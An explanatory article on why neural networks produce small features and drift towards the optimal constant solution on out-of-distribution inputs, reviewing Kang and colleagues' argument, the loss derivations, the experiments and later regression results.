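# Why neural networks give small features and average predictions on unfamiliar inputs

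## Features, biases and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets them by repeatedly lowering a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. After training, the network may receive inputs that look little like these examples, such as a sketch when the training set had only photographs, a badly blurred scan, or a picture of a kind of object missing from the training labels. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), because they come from a different distribution than the training data. The network still computes an output for them.

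Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs often drifts towards one particular constant. This constant, which they named the optimal constant solution (OCS), is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. They attribute this drift to the vectors of numbers that the network computes between input and output, which become small when the input is unfamiliar.

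### From picture to probabilities

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the standard beginner's case. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels takes three numbers per pixel, so 30,000 numbers in all, and the task is to find a good map from those numbers to "cat" or "dog". A deep network builds the map from a series of simple steps called layers. As *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) describes it, each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry:

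$$\phi_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i \phi_i + b_i), \qquad \phi_1 = x.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_i$ is the layer's weight matrix, $b_i$ is its bias, and the vector $\phi_i$ is a feature. The function $\sigma$ is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(t) = \max\{0, t\}$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training chooses the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The weights multiply values that depend on the input, so the bias is the only term in a layer that does not depend on it.

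The last layer deserves its own symbols. Write $h$ for the feature that reaches it. The network computes $Wh + b$, where $W$ has one row per class and $b$ has one entry per class. Each class thus receives a score, called a logit: the dot product of $h$ with that class's row, plus that class's bias. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

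and the largest of these probabilities is what the literature means by the network's "confidence".

The feature norm $\|h\|$ is the Euclidean length of $h$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If $h$ becomes ten times shorter without changing direction, $Wh$ also becomes ten times smaller, but $b$ does not change. For example, suppose a toy classifier has two features, and $W$ has a cat row of $(1, -1)$ and a dog row of $(-1, 1)$. Its bias is $(0, 1)$, which favours dogs somewhat, as might happen if the training set held more dogs than cats. We start with a cat picture whose features are $h = (2, 0)$ and shrink them step by step.

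| Features $h$ | $Wh$ | $Wh + b$ | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −1) | 95% | 5% |
| (0.2, 0) | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 35% | 65% |
| (0.02, 0) | (0.02, −0.02) | (0.02, 0.98) | 28% | 72% |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 27% | 73% |

Shrinking the features tenfold moves the output most of the way to what the bias alone would give. It also changes the answer from cat to dog. The features contain no new evidence for dog, but the evidence for cat is now too weak to outweigh the bias, which favors dog.

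The signal can also vanish at an earlier layer. If $W_k\phi_k$ falls to zero at layer $k$, that layer outputs $\sigma(b_k)$, a fixed vector that the remaining layers process as usual. The network's output is again a constant, built from the biases of layers $k$ onwards. Kang and colleagues call this the accumulation of model constants.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a classifier with only two last-layer features, so that every image could be plotted as a point in the plane. The training set was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Photographs of house numbers, from the unfamiliar SVHN dataset, landed near the origin, which means their features were small.

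### New inputs and new classes

An input can be unfamiliar in two quite different ways, and the experiments in this field do not all use the same one.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, differs between training and test, but the rule that connects inputs to labels, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", so a right answer exists and the network could in principle give it.

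Novel-class shift, which most papers call semantic shift, occurs when inputs belong to classes that were not in the training set. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines it as a shift in which the training and test sets have no labels in common. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies. No food category is correct for a selfie, so the best response is to reject it.

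Kang and colleagues study covariate shift, whereas much of the earlier evidence about confidence comes from giving a classifier images from an unrelated dataset. This usually changes both the classes and the look of the pictures. House numbers, for example, differ from animals and vehicles in both respects. That evidence is relevant to the claim about constants, but it does not test quite the same situation. Covariate shift is also a broad category. Yang and colleagues include changes of style as well as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to mislead the network. There is no obvious reason why a network should respond to these two kinds of input in the same way.

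### High confidence, but lower than usual

Before 2023, most researchers would probably have predicted that a network would be wrong and highly confident on strange inputs. Much of that expectation goes back to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which presented images that no human would recognise but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99 percent confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) then proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100 percent as one multiplies almost any input by an ever larger factor. The view is still common. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements from a decade of papers that softmax probabilities are no guide to gaps in what a network has learned.

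In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported seemingly contrary evidence that classifiers are less confident on foreign images than on ordinary test images. They measured the difference with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen foreign one. Chance gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95 percent, high enough to use confidence to detect foreign images.

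The same paper also contains some of the best evidence for overconfidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), its average confidence was 91 percent. Yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits by confidence was 90 percent. AUROC can be high despite the overconfidence because it depends only on how confidence on noise compares with confidence on digits. Confidence of 91 percent is far too high for noise, but it is lower than what the network usually gives a real digit.

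Softmax can remain confident even when the features shrink considerably. If the two logits in a two-class problem differ by 10 for a familiar input, the confidence is 99.995 percent. Ignoring the bias, shrinking the features to a third of their length reduces the difference to 3.3, which still gives about 97 percent. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) writes each logit as $\|w_i\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight vector for class $i$, $h$ is the feature vector, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The feature norm therefore acts like an inverse temperature, so a shorter $h$ flattens the probabilities however the classes are arranged. In the networks examined in the paper, OOD inputs tended to have shorter last-layer features.

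The choice of inputs also matters. Nguyen and colleagues searched for their images with an evolutionary algorithm that kept whichever image raised the confidence most. Against the digit classifier, this worked within 50 generations. Against a network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the version of the search that started from pixel noise did much worse. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was about 22 percent, although 45 classes reached 99 percent. A second version, which evolved regular patterns, reached a median of 88 percent. These experiments show that a search can find meaningless images that a network classifies with high confidence, but they don't measure how a network behaves on a typical blurred or unusual photograph.

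The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns a different kind of unusual input, one scaled up without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so images can't be scaled this way, and Hein and colleagues note that their result does not directly apply to images. Pearce and colleagues think that pictures of two-dimensional toy problems have misled people here. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to push a training point outwards, and a ReLU network then pushes the features outwards too. An unfamiliar photograph is not a familiar one with its pixel values scaled up. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes much the same distinction between outputs that grow without limit and outputs that settle to a constant, and treats both results as correct in their own regimes.

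Softmax confidence is still not a good detector everywhere. Pearce and colleagues put its AUROC at between 75 and 99 percent across datasets and architectures. To investigate the errors, they trained a common image network (ResNet18) on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. On average, they attributed 4.2 percentage points of the shortfall to the softmax layer, mostly because OOD features landed in regions of high confidence. They attributed another 7.4 points to overlap, where an unfamiliar input and a training input have nearly the same last-layer features. In such cases the features have not shrunk, and the network treats the unfamiliar input as a familiar one. Hendrycks and Gimpel's weakest result, an AUROC of 61 percent, came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and applied to weblogs, which they describe as unusually close to the training data.

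### Neural collapse

What Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) call neural collapse helps to explain why familiar inputs should have features that suit the weights so well. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, they trained three types of image network on seven datasets and continued training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set. In this late phase, the last-layer features of each class gathered ever more tightly around the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as geometry allows. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means tends to $-1/(C-1)$, so two classes have means that point in opposite directions, like the two rows in the cat-and-dog example. The rows of $W$ lined up with the class means, and the network's decision reduced to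 picking the class with the nearest mean. Complete collapse needs very long training, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the same trends appear well before that. Collapse mainly occurs in the features of training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test images do not collapse in the same way, even when the images come from the training distribution.

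### The argument in four premises

Kang and colleagues first presented their work at a 2023 workshop on spurious correlations, under the more tentative title *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. The final version, published at ICLR in 2024, claims that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to be closer to the OCS when the inputs are less likely under the training distribution. The paper explains this tendency with an argument that has four premises.

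1. The features of unfamiliar inputs align less with the weights. In a trained network the training features and the weight matrices share a small number of directions, and unfamiliar features lie partly outside them.
2. Because of this, unfamiliar features lose magnitude as they pass through the layers.
3. Because the features are small, the accumulated constants dominate the output.
4. The accumulated constants approximate the OCS.

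The toy classifier illustrates the step from premise 1 to premise 2. The feature $(1.4, 1.4)$ is about as long as $(2, 0)$, but it is perpendicular to both rows of $W$, so $Wh$ is zero and the output is the bias. The step does not always hold, because the size of $Wh$ depends on the length of $h$ as well as its direction. A long enough feature can produce large logits even when most of it is perpendicular to the rows of $W$. Poor alignment and small magnitude therefore need to be measured separately.

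Premise 3 follows almost from arithmetic alone once the features shrink enough. How much they must shrink depends on the network. In the example with a logit difference of 10, features at a third of their usual length still left the output far from constant.

The other three premises do not imply premise 4. If the toy classifier had a bias of $(5, 0)$, it would answer "cat" with 99 percent confidence when its features vanished, whatever the mix of cats and dogs in the training data. It would still revert to a constant, but a bad one. The lower confidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured is therefore good evidence that something shrinks, but much weaker evidence about which output the network approaches. When the classes are equally common, the OCS is an even split, but any network with negligible biases would also give an even split when its features vanish. Distinguishing these two explanations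 requires tasks where the OCS is not an even split.

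## The best prediction that ignores the input

Kang and colleagues write the OCS as a minimisation over the training labels:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $f$ ranges over everything the network could output. The formula does not include the inputs, so anyone with the labels can compute the OCS before training a network. It is optimal only among constants, as *Exactness at Inference* points out, and may be a poor answer for any particular input.

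### One constant for each loss

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification. If the network gives the correct class $y$ a probability of $q_y$, the loss is $-\log q_y$. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of training labels that belong to class $i$. These shares together form the label marginal $\pi$. A network that always outputs the same probabilities $q$ has an average loss of

$$-\sum_i \pi_i \log q_i = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q).$$

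The first term, $H(\pi) = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$, is the entropy of the labels, which does not depend on $q$. The second, $\sum_i \pi_i \log(\pi_i/q_i)$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q = \pi$ and positive otherwise. The only optimal constant prediction is therefore $q = \pi$, the label marginal. The corresponding logits are $z_i = \log \pi_i + c$, where $c$ can be any number because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

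If the prediction is a constant $f$, the average squared error is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - f)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero shows that the error is smallest when $f$ equals the label mean $\bar{y}$. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) states the same result. For absolute error, the best constant is the median, which can be well below the mean for skewed labels such as incomes.

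Some regression networks output two numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe a bell curve over possible labels. The usual loss for them is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Up to constants it is

$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best constant $\mu$ is again $\bar{y}$, whatever $\sigma$ is. Putting this in and averaging gives $\log\sigma^2 + V/\sigma^2$, where $V$ is the variance of the training labels, and this expression is smallest at $\sigma^2 = V$. The label variance has two parts:

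$$V = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]).$$

The first part is the noise that remains when the input is known, and the second is the variation that the input explains. On familiar inputs a well-trained network only needs to allow for the noise. Without the input it has to allow for both. Imagine a network that estimates ages from photographs, where the ages in the training set have a mean of 35 years and a standard deviation of 20. On familiar faces it might predict a standard deviation of 5 years, while its OCS has a standard deviation of 20. (Kang and colleagues' appendix prints the formula for the variance under the symbol $\sigma$. Read literally, it would give a standard deviation of 400 years here.)

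The exponential loss matters because Kang and colleagues use it in their theorem. It applies to two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a network with a single output $f$, and it equals $e^{-yf}$. The paper refers to the OCS for this loss without writing it out, but the derivation is short. If a share $p$ of the labels is $+1$, a constant output has an average loss of $p\,e^{-f} + (1-p)\,e^{f}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{2f} = p/(1-p)$, so

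$$f^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is half the log-odds of the classes. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes and one output, gives the full log-odds. With nine positive labels for every negative one, the two constants are 1.10 and 2.20. The OCS depends on the loss, so checking whether a network's bias matches it requires knowing which loss the network was trained with.

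Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much a given family of models can learn about a label from an input. Their measure is the lowest log loss the family can reach without the input minus the lowest it can reach with it. The OCS reaches the first of these losses because it is the best prediction that ignores the input. That loss is the Shannon entropy of the labels if the family contains every possible model, and the label variance, up to a constant, if the family contains only bell curves with a fixed width.

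### A 90/10 example

In a two-class problem where 90 percent of the training labels belong to a common class and 10 percent to a rare one, the OCS under cross-entropy is the label marginal, 90/10. Suppose the trained network is always right on familiar inputs and assigns the correct class a probability of 99 percent. The table below gives the entropy of four possible outputs in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and their distance from the OCS. The distance is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{prediction} \,\|\, \text{OCS})$, which Kang and colleagues use for classifiers.

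| Output | Common | Rare | Entropy | Distance from marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input, common class | 99% | 1% | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Familiar input, rare class | 1% | 99% | 0.056 | 2.225 |
| OCS | 90% | 10% | 0.325 | 0 |
| Zero logits | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.511 |

Zero logits always give a uniform prediction, which is a poor choice of constant prediction here. Its average loss on the training labels is 0.693, compared with 0.325 for the optimal constant solution (OCS).

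The two constants also imply opposite changes in the output's distance from the marginal. Averaged over familiar inputs in their 90/10 proportions, this distance is 0.287. It would fall to zero if unfamiliar inputs sent the network to its OCS, and rise to 0.511 if they merely sent the logits to zero. The rise would not be steady for every input, though. As the logits of a familiar common-class input shrink, the distance first falls, reaching zero when they have lost slightly more than half their size and the output is 90/10. It then rises as the output moves towards 50/50. Results on moderately unfamiliar inputs could therefore look like evidence for the OCS when the logits were just shrinking, so the test also needs strongly shifted inputs.

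The mix of labels in the test set also affects the average distance. If the unfamiliar images all came from the common class, the average distance would be 0.071 even if the network treated them exactly like familiar ones, and this would look like a large move towards the OCS. Kang and colleagues therefore warn that their measure is informative only when the datasets have roughly the same distribution of labels.

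### Uniform outputs and maximum entropy

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* that the uniform distribution is the right output for unfamiliar images only when the training classes are balanced. They use Bayes' rule to show that if an unfamiliar input is statistically independent of the training labels, then $P(y \mid x) = P(y)$, the label marginal. Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar images have often taken the uniform distribution as the natural output.

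They tested the idea on a network trained on a very unbalanced selection of ImageNet classes. The detector GradNorm uses the divergence between a uniform distribution and the network's output. Replacing the uniform distribution with the label marginal raised GradNorm's average AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images from 71.3 to 76.1 percent. A similar correction to plain softmax confidence raised the AUROC only from 60.0 to 60.7 percent. These results favor the marginal over the uniform distribution as a reference point, but they do not show that the network's outputs reach it. The independence assumption also fits novel classes much better than covariate shift. A cartoon cat still carries information about the label "cat", so the marginal is not the correct prediction for it, even if a network outputs it.

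More direct evidence comes from Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They ran 300,000 unrelated small images through two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained on balanced data and the other on "long-tailed" data, in which airplanes were the most common class and trucks, the rarest, had a hundredth as many examples. With long-tailed training, the share of unrelated images classified as airplanes rose from 11.5 to 25.0 percent, and the share classified as trucks fell from 16.2 to 3.5 percent. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found the same bias toward common classes among the unfamiliar images that three detectors wrongly accepted as familiar.

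This is hard to explain if the logits go to zero, but it doesn't clearly confirm the OCS either. If every output had equalled the marginal, airplane would have been the top class for all 300,000 images. Cats, only the fourth most common training class, received 24.9 percent of the images, almost as many as airplanes. Perhaps many of the images looked more like cats than like trucks. Liu and colleagues attribute the tilt toward common classes to the larger regions of feature space those classes occupy, which could happen without the features shrinking. Average probabilities would have been more useful here than counts of the top class.

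The OCS is not always the prediction with maximum entropy. Kang and colleagues describe it as maximally cautious, which is fair when the classes are balanced. But in the 90/10 example, the OCS is 90 percent confident, and its entropy is less than half the maximum. Xu and colleagues show that, for a broad group of distributions that includes class probabilities and bell curves, the OCS has the highest entropy among distributions that match certain averages of the labels. With two classes, the distribution must match the share of each class, so there is only one possibility. For the age network, the averages fix the mean and variance. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 years would have more entropy than the OCS, but it would fit the labels worse.

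### Why balanced classes hide the difference

With $C$ equally common classes, the label marginal is uniform and the distance from it becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \log C - H(q).$$

Many standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, have balanced classes, so the OCS for cross-entropy is the uniform distribution. For these datasets, moving towards the OCS is the same as gaining entropy, and shrinking logits would also have this effect. Kang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that smaller outputs would explain their cross-entropy results equally well.

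Kang and colleagues use Gaussian regression to distinguish reversion to the OCS from shrinkage towards zero. If the age network's two outputs, the predicted age and its standard deviation, shrank towards zero, the network would predict that unfamiliar people were newborns, and it would be more certain of this than of its usual predictions. If it reverted to the OCS, the predicted age would move towards 35 and the standard deviation would rise from 5 towards 20. Reversion therefore requires one of the outputs to grow, and Kang and colleagues report that it does. Squared error can also distinguish the two explanations if the label mean is not zero, as in their reward-prediction task, where the OCS is −3.5 for every class.

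But the regression test depends on how one sets up the outputs. Researchers commonly rescale labels to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and have the network output the logarithm of the variance so that the variance is always positive. Two outputs of zero then stand for a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which is the OCS. On familiar inputs the predicted variance would be below 1 and its logarithm negative, so shrinking that output towards zero would raise the variance, which would fit both explanations. The argument works for networks that output the standard deviation itself, as Kang and colleagues describe theirs.

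### Gaussian processes revert by construction

Some statistical models return to a fixed prediction because their formulas require it. The best-known example is the Gaussian process, which starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the training data. The user chooses a prior mean $h(x)$, which is the prediction before any data, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which sets how strongly the value at one input bears on the value at another. *A brief note on understanding neural networks as Gaussian processes* (2021) gives the updated prediction as

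$$h^*(x) = h(x) + k(X, x)^{\mathsf T}\,[K + \sigma_\epsilon^2 I]^{-1}\,(y - h(X)),$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and labels, $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. The new input affects the correction only through $k(X, x)$. If the kernel between $x$ and every training input is zero, the whole correction vanishes and the prediction is $h(x)$. The predicted variance returns to its prior value for the same reason. *Invariant Manifolds and Rate Constants in Driven Chemical Reactions* (2019) shows this with a squared-exponential kernel, which falls off quickly with distance. The uncertainty band is narrow around the training points and widens to the prior band away from them.

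The prior mean isn't always the OCS. Users often set it to zero, which equals the label mean only if they have centred the labels. Whether predictions return to the prior mean also depends on the kernel. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel, $k(x, x') = x \cdot x'$, which grows with distance, extrapolates along a straight line.

An ordinary neural network has no prior mean, and no term in its formula has to vanish when the input is far from the training data. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), networks that differed only in their random seed made different predictions on inputs outside the range of the training data, especially when that data had no noise. In *Exactness at Inference*, small networks learned $x^2$ from inputs between −3 and 3. If those inputs are evenly spread, the label mean, and so the OCS for squared error, is 3. A network with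 GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$. A network with sigmoid units, whose individual outputs are bounded, settled to constants far from the training data, about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

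## What was measured on images, text and regression

Kang and colleagues tested for reversion by comparing whole datasets. They ran each trained network on held-out data from the training distribution and on one or more shifted datasets. For each dataset, they measured how easily a classifier could tell it from the training data and how far the network's outputs were from the OCS. If networks revert, their outputs should be closer to the OCS on datasets that are easier to tell from the training data.

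### Eight datasets and three losses

| Training data | Shifted test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR10-C: artificial corruptions of rising strength | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, cut to 200 classes | ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | Same classes, new subclasses | ResNet18 |
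| BREEDS non-living-26 | Same classes, new subclasses | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other customers | DistilBERT |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images of patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace, for predicting age | Faces with Gaussian blur | VGG-style |

ResNet and VGG are families of image networks, and DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model. Kang and colleagues trained each network five times. They used the six datasets with class labels for two tasks. The first was ordinary classification with cross-entropy loss. In the second, the network predicted the reward for each possible action and was trained with squared error. Naming the right class earned +1, naming a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. On the skin lesion and face datasets, where the labels are numbers, the networks output a mean and a standard deviation and were trained with the Gaussian loss.

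They measured shift with what they call the OOD score. For images, they passed both datasets through a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to its features to tell the datasets apart, with half of the examples from each dataset. The score is the average probability this classifier gives that a shifted input comes from the shifted dataset. It is 0.5 if the datasets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For text, they used a DistilBERT classifier to distinguish the datasets.

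Kang and colleagues measured the distance between the network's prediction and the OCS for each input, then averaged it over the dataset. They used KL divergence for the cross-entropy and Gaussian networks and squared error for the reward networks. The average distance fell as the OOD score rose, on images and reviews and for all three losses. They describe the trend as relatively consistent, with exceptions that include adversarial images and faces with impulse noise.

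The trend is easiest to judge where the shift increases in steps, as with CIFAR10-C and the blurred faces. ImageNet has only two shifted datasets and OfficeHome three, so the evidence there comes from only a few points. The error bars show the variation over five training runs, but not how much the result depends on the choice of shifted datasets.

### Rotated digits and noisy cars

Kang and colleagues also tracked the predictions for single classes as the shift grew. They trained one set of networks on upright MNIST digits and tested them on the digit 6, rotated by increasing angles. They trained another set on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it on automobiles with increasing noise. The correct label stayed the same, but the average prediction moved away from it and towards the OCS. Under cross-entropy, this meant the probabilities spread out over the ten classes.

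The Gaussian networks predicted a larger variance as the rotation or noise increased. As discussed in the previous section, this rise is evidence against simple shrinkage.

The CIFAR-10 case has another possible explanation, though. A Gaussian network needs numbers as labels, and the obvious choice is the class numbers from 0 to 9. The OCS then has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.9. Automobiles are class 1 and trucks are class 9, so for an image equally likely to show either, the best prediction would be a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. That is also close to the OCS, even though the prediction would still depend on the image. Ages don't have this problem, because a face whose age is unclear usually suggests a range of neighbouring ages.

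These illustrations also plot predictions averaged over the test images, which can hide confident individual predictions. For example, a network could assign each of ten noisy cars to a different class, with a probability of 0.91 for that class and 0.01 for each of the others. Nine of the ten answers would be confidently wrong, but the average prediction would be 0.1 for every class, the same as the OCS.

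The distance in the main experiments avoids this because it compares each prediction with the OCS before averaging. Write $q_i$ for the prediction on input $i$, $\bar q$ for the average prediction and $\pi$ for the label marginal. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, \pi) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q).$$

A plot of averages shows only the first term on the right, which is zero for the ten cars. The second term, which measures how much the predictions differ from each other, is 1.80. The sum reaches zero only if every individual prediction moves to the marginal. The average predicted variance is safer than the average class probability because variances are never negative and cannot cancel. If their average rises, at least some of them have risen.

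### What a smaller distance means for each loss

The previous section's identity for balanced classes, in which the distance is $\log C$ minus the entropy of the prediction, also gives 1.80. With ten classes, $\log C$ is 2.303. A prediction of 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.500, so the distance is about 1.80.

For CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy result therefore shows only that entropy rises with the OOD score, and the same is nearly true for any dataset whose classes are of similar size. The result is still useful for covariate shift, because Hendrycks and Gimpel had mostly compared familiar images with unrelated ones.

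The reward task is a better test. On a familiar picture, a good network with ten classes predicts +1 for the right class and −4 for the other nine. The OCS is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the squared distance between the two is $4.5^2 + 9 \times 0.5^2 = 22.5$. If all the outputs went to zero, the distance would rise to $10 \times 3.5^2 = 122.5$. Shrinking the outputs by a common factor can reduce it a little at first, but never below about 19. A fall well below 19 would be good evidence that the outputs move toward the OCS rather than simply shrink. Kang and colleagues report that the average predicted rewards for noisy automobiles approached the OCS. The per-input distances are better evidence than this plot, which again shows averages, because ten cars confidently assigned to ten different classes would also give an average of −3.5.

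For two bell curves, one with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and the other being the OCS with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$, the KL divergence is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12.$$

The age network from the previous section had a standard deviation of 5 years on familiar faces, and its OCS had a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20. If its predictions are well calibrated, the average distance on familiar faces is $\log(20/5)$, or 1.39. If it then predicted 35 for every blurred face but kept a standard deviation of 5, the distance would fall to 0.92, even though the network would be badly overconfident. A smaller distance on faces or skin lesions can therefore come from the mean alone. The separate evidence that the variance rises comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

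### Limits of the OOD score

Kang and colleagues want the OOD score to indicate how badly a network will generalise to the shifted data, but they give a case in which it does not. Suppose a test set contains only pictures like those in the training set that share one feature, such as red cars. A classifier can tell this set from the full training set fairly well, so the test set gets a high score. Yet the network has seen many red cars in training and will probably handle them well.

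The score also reaches its maximum of 1 once a classifier can separate the two datasets perfectly, so shifting the data further doesn't raise it. A small change that leaves an obvious mark on every picture could get the same score as a complete change of subject. And because the score is computed for a whole dataset, it doesn't identify which pictures are unfamiliar. The experiments show a relation between averages, while the hypothesis is about individual inputs that are unlikely under the training distribution.

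The paper's other caveat is that distances to the OCS are comparable only between datasets with similar labels. CIFAR10-C and the blurred faces meet this condition because blur and artificial noise don't change the labels, but skin images from different countries may not.

### The Amazon reviews

The evidence on text comes from one dataset of customer reviews, in which the natural shift is from one group of customers to another. To strengthen this shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews from the second group that the network had misclassified.

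This selection could produce much of the result by itself, because classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Even without any shift, a well-calibrated network might classify the easy half of the reviews with 95 percent confidence and the hard half with 55 percent. It would get 5 percent of the easy reviews and 45 percent of the hard ones wrong, so hard reviews would make up nine tenths of its errors. Keeping only the errors would lower its average confidence from 75 to 59 percent. The same selection may also make the reviews easier to tell from the training set, which would raise the OOD score.

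Reviews could have been an unusually good test because star ratings usually lean heavily towards five stars. The label marginal is therefore far from uniform, so a move towards it would differ from a plain rise in entropy. But misclassified reviews probably contain disproportionately many of the rarer ratings, which introduces the change in labels that the authors warn about. A comparison on all the shifted reviews, or on misclassified reviews from both groups of customers, would have been easier to interpret.

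### Later results on regression

There are few direct replications. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole design, though several have, for other reasons, measured how networks behave under distribution shift.

The closest comparison suggests the opposite. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to predict a mean and a variance for the age of each face in UTKFace, much as Kang and colleagues did, and then corrupted the test images. The negative log-likelihood is high when a network is confident and wrong, and its median over ten training runs rose from 0.39 on ordinary faces to 8.36 on corrupted ones.

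If a network was well calibrated on familiar faces, reverting to the OCS would raise its loss by only $\log(\sigma_0/\sigma)$, which is 1.39 in the age example. For this to raise the loss by eight, the ages in the training set would have to be spread about 2,900 times as widely as the network's usual errors. So the network must have made far too confident predictions on at least some of the corrupted faces. A few terrible predictions can dominate the average loss, so many of the other faces may still have followed the pattern.

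Ziomek and colleagues also compared the network with a fixed bell curve, using the mean and variance of the network's own predictions on the training data. This curve is close to the OCS but slightly too narrow, because it leaves out the noise in the labels. On corrupted faces, this constant prediction was substantially better than the network's. Their proposed method, which shifts weight from the network to the constant as inputs become less like the training data, reduced the loss to 1.57. The method would have gained little if the network had already reverted fully to a constant prediction.

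The contrast with Kang and colleagues' blurred faces is hard to attribute to one cause. The corruptions were more varied, and impulse noise on faces was already a known exception. *Exactness at Inference* doesn't easily explain the contrast, because it predicts convergence to a constant when inputs are high-dimensional or the network normalises its activations, and both conditions hold for a ResNet applied to face images. Gustafsson (2023) introduced the skin-lesion benchmark in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* and likewise found important limitations in common uncertainty methods across eight image regression datasets. Haq (2025), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, assumes that modern regression networks are usually overconfident under distribution shift.

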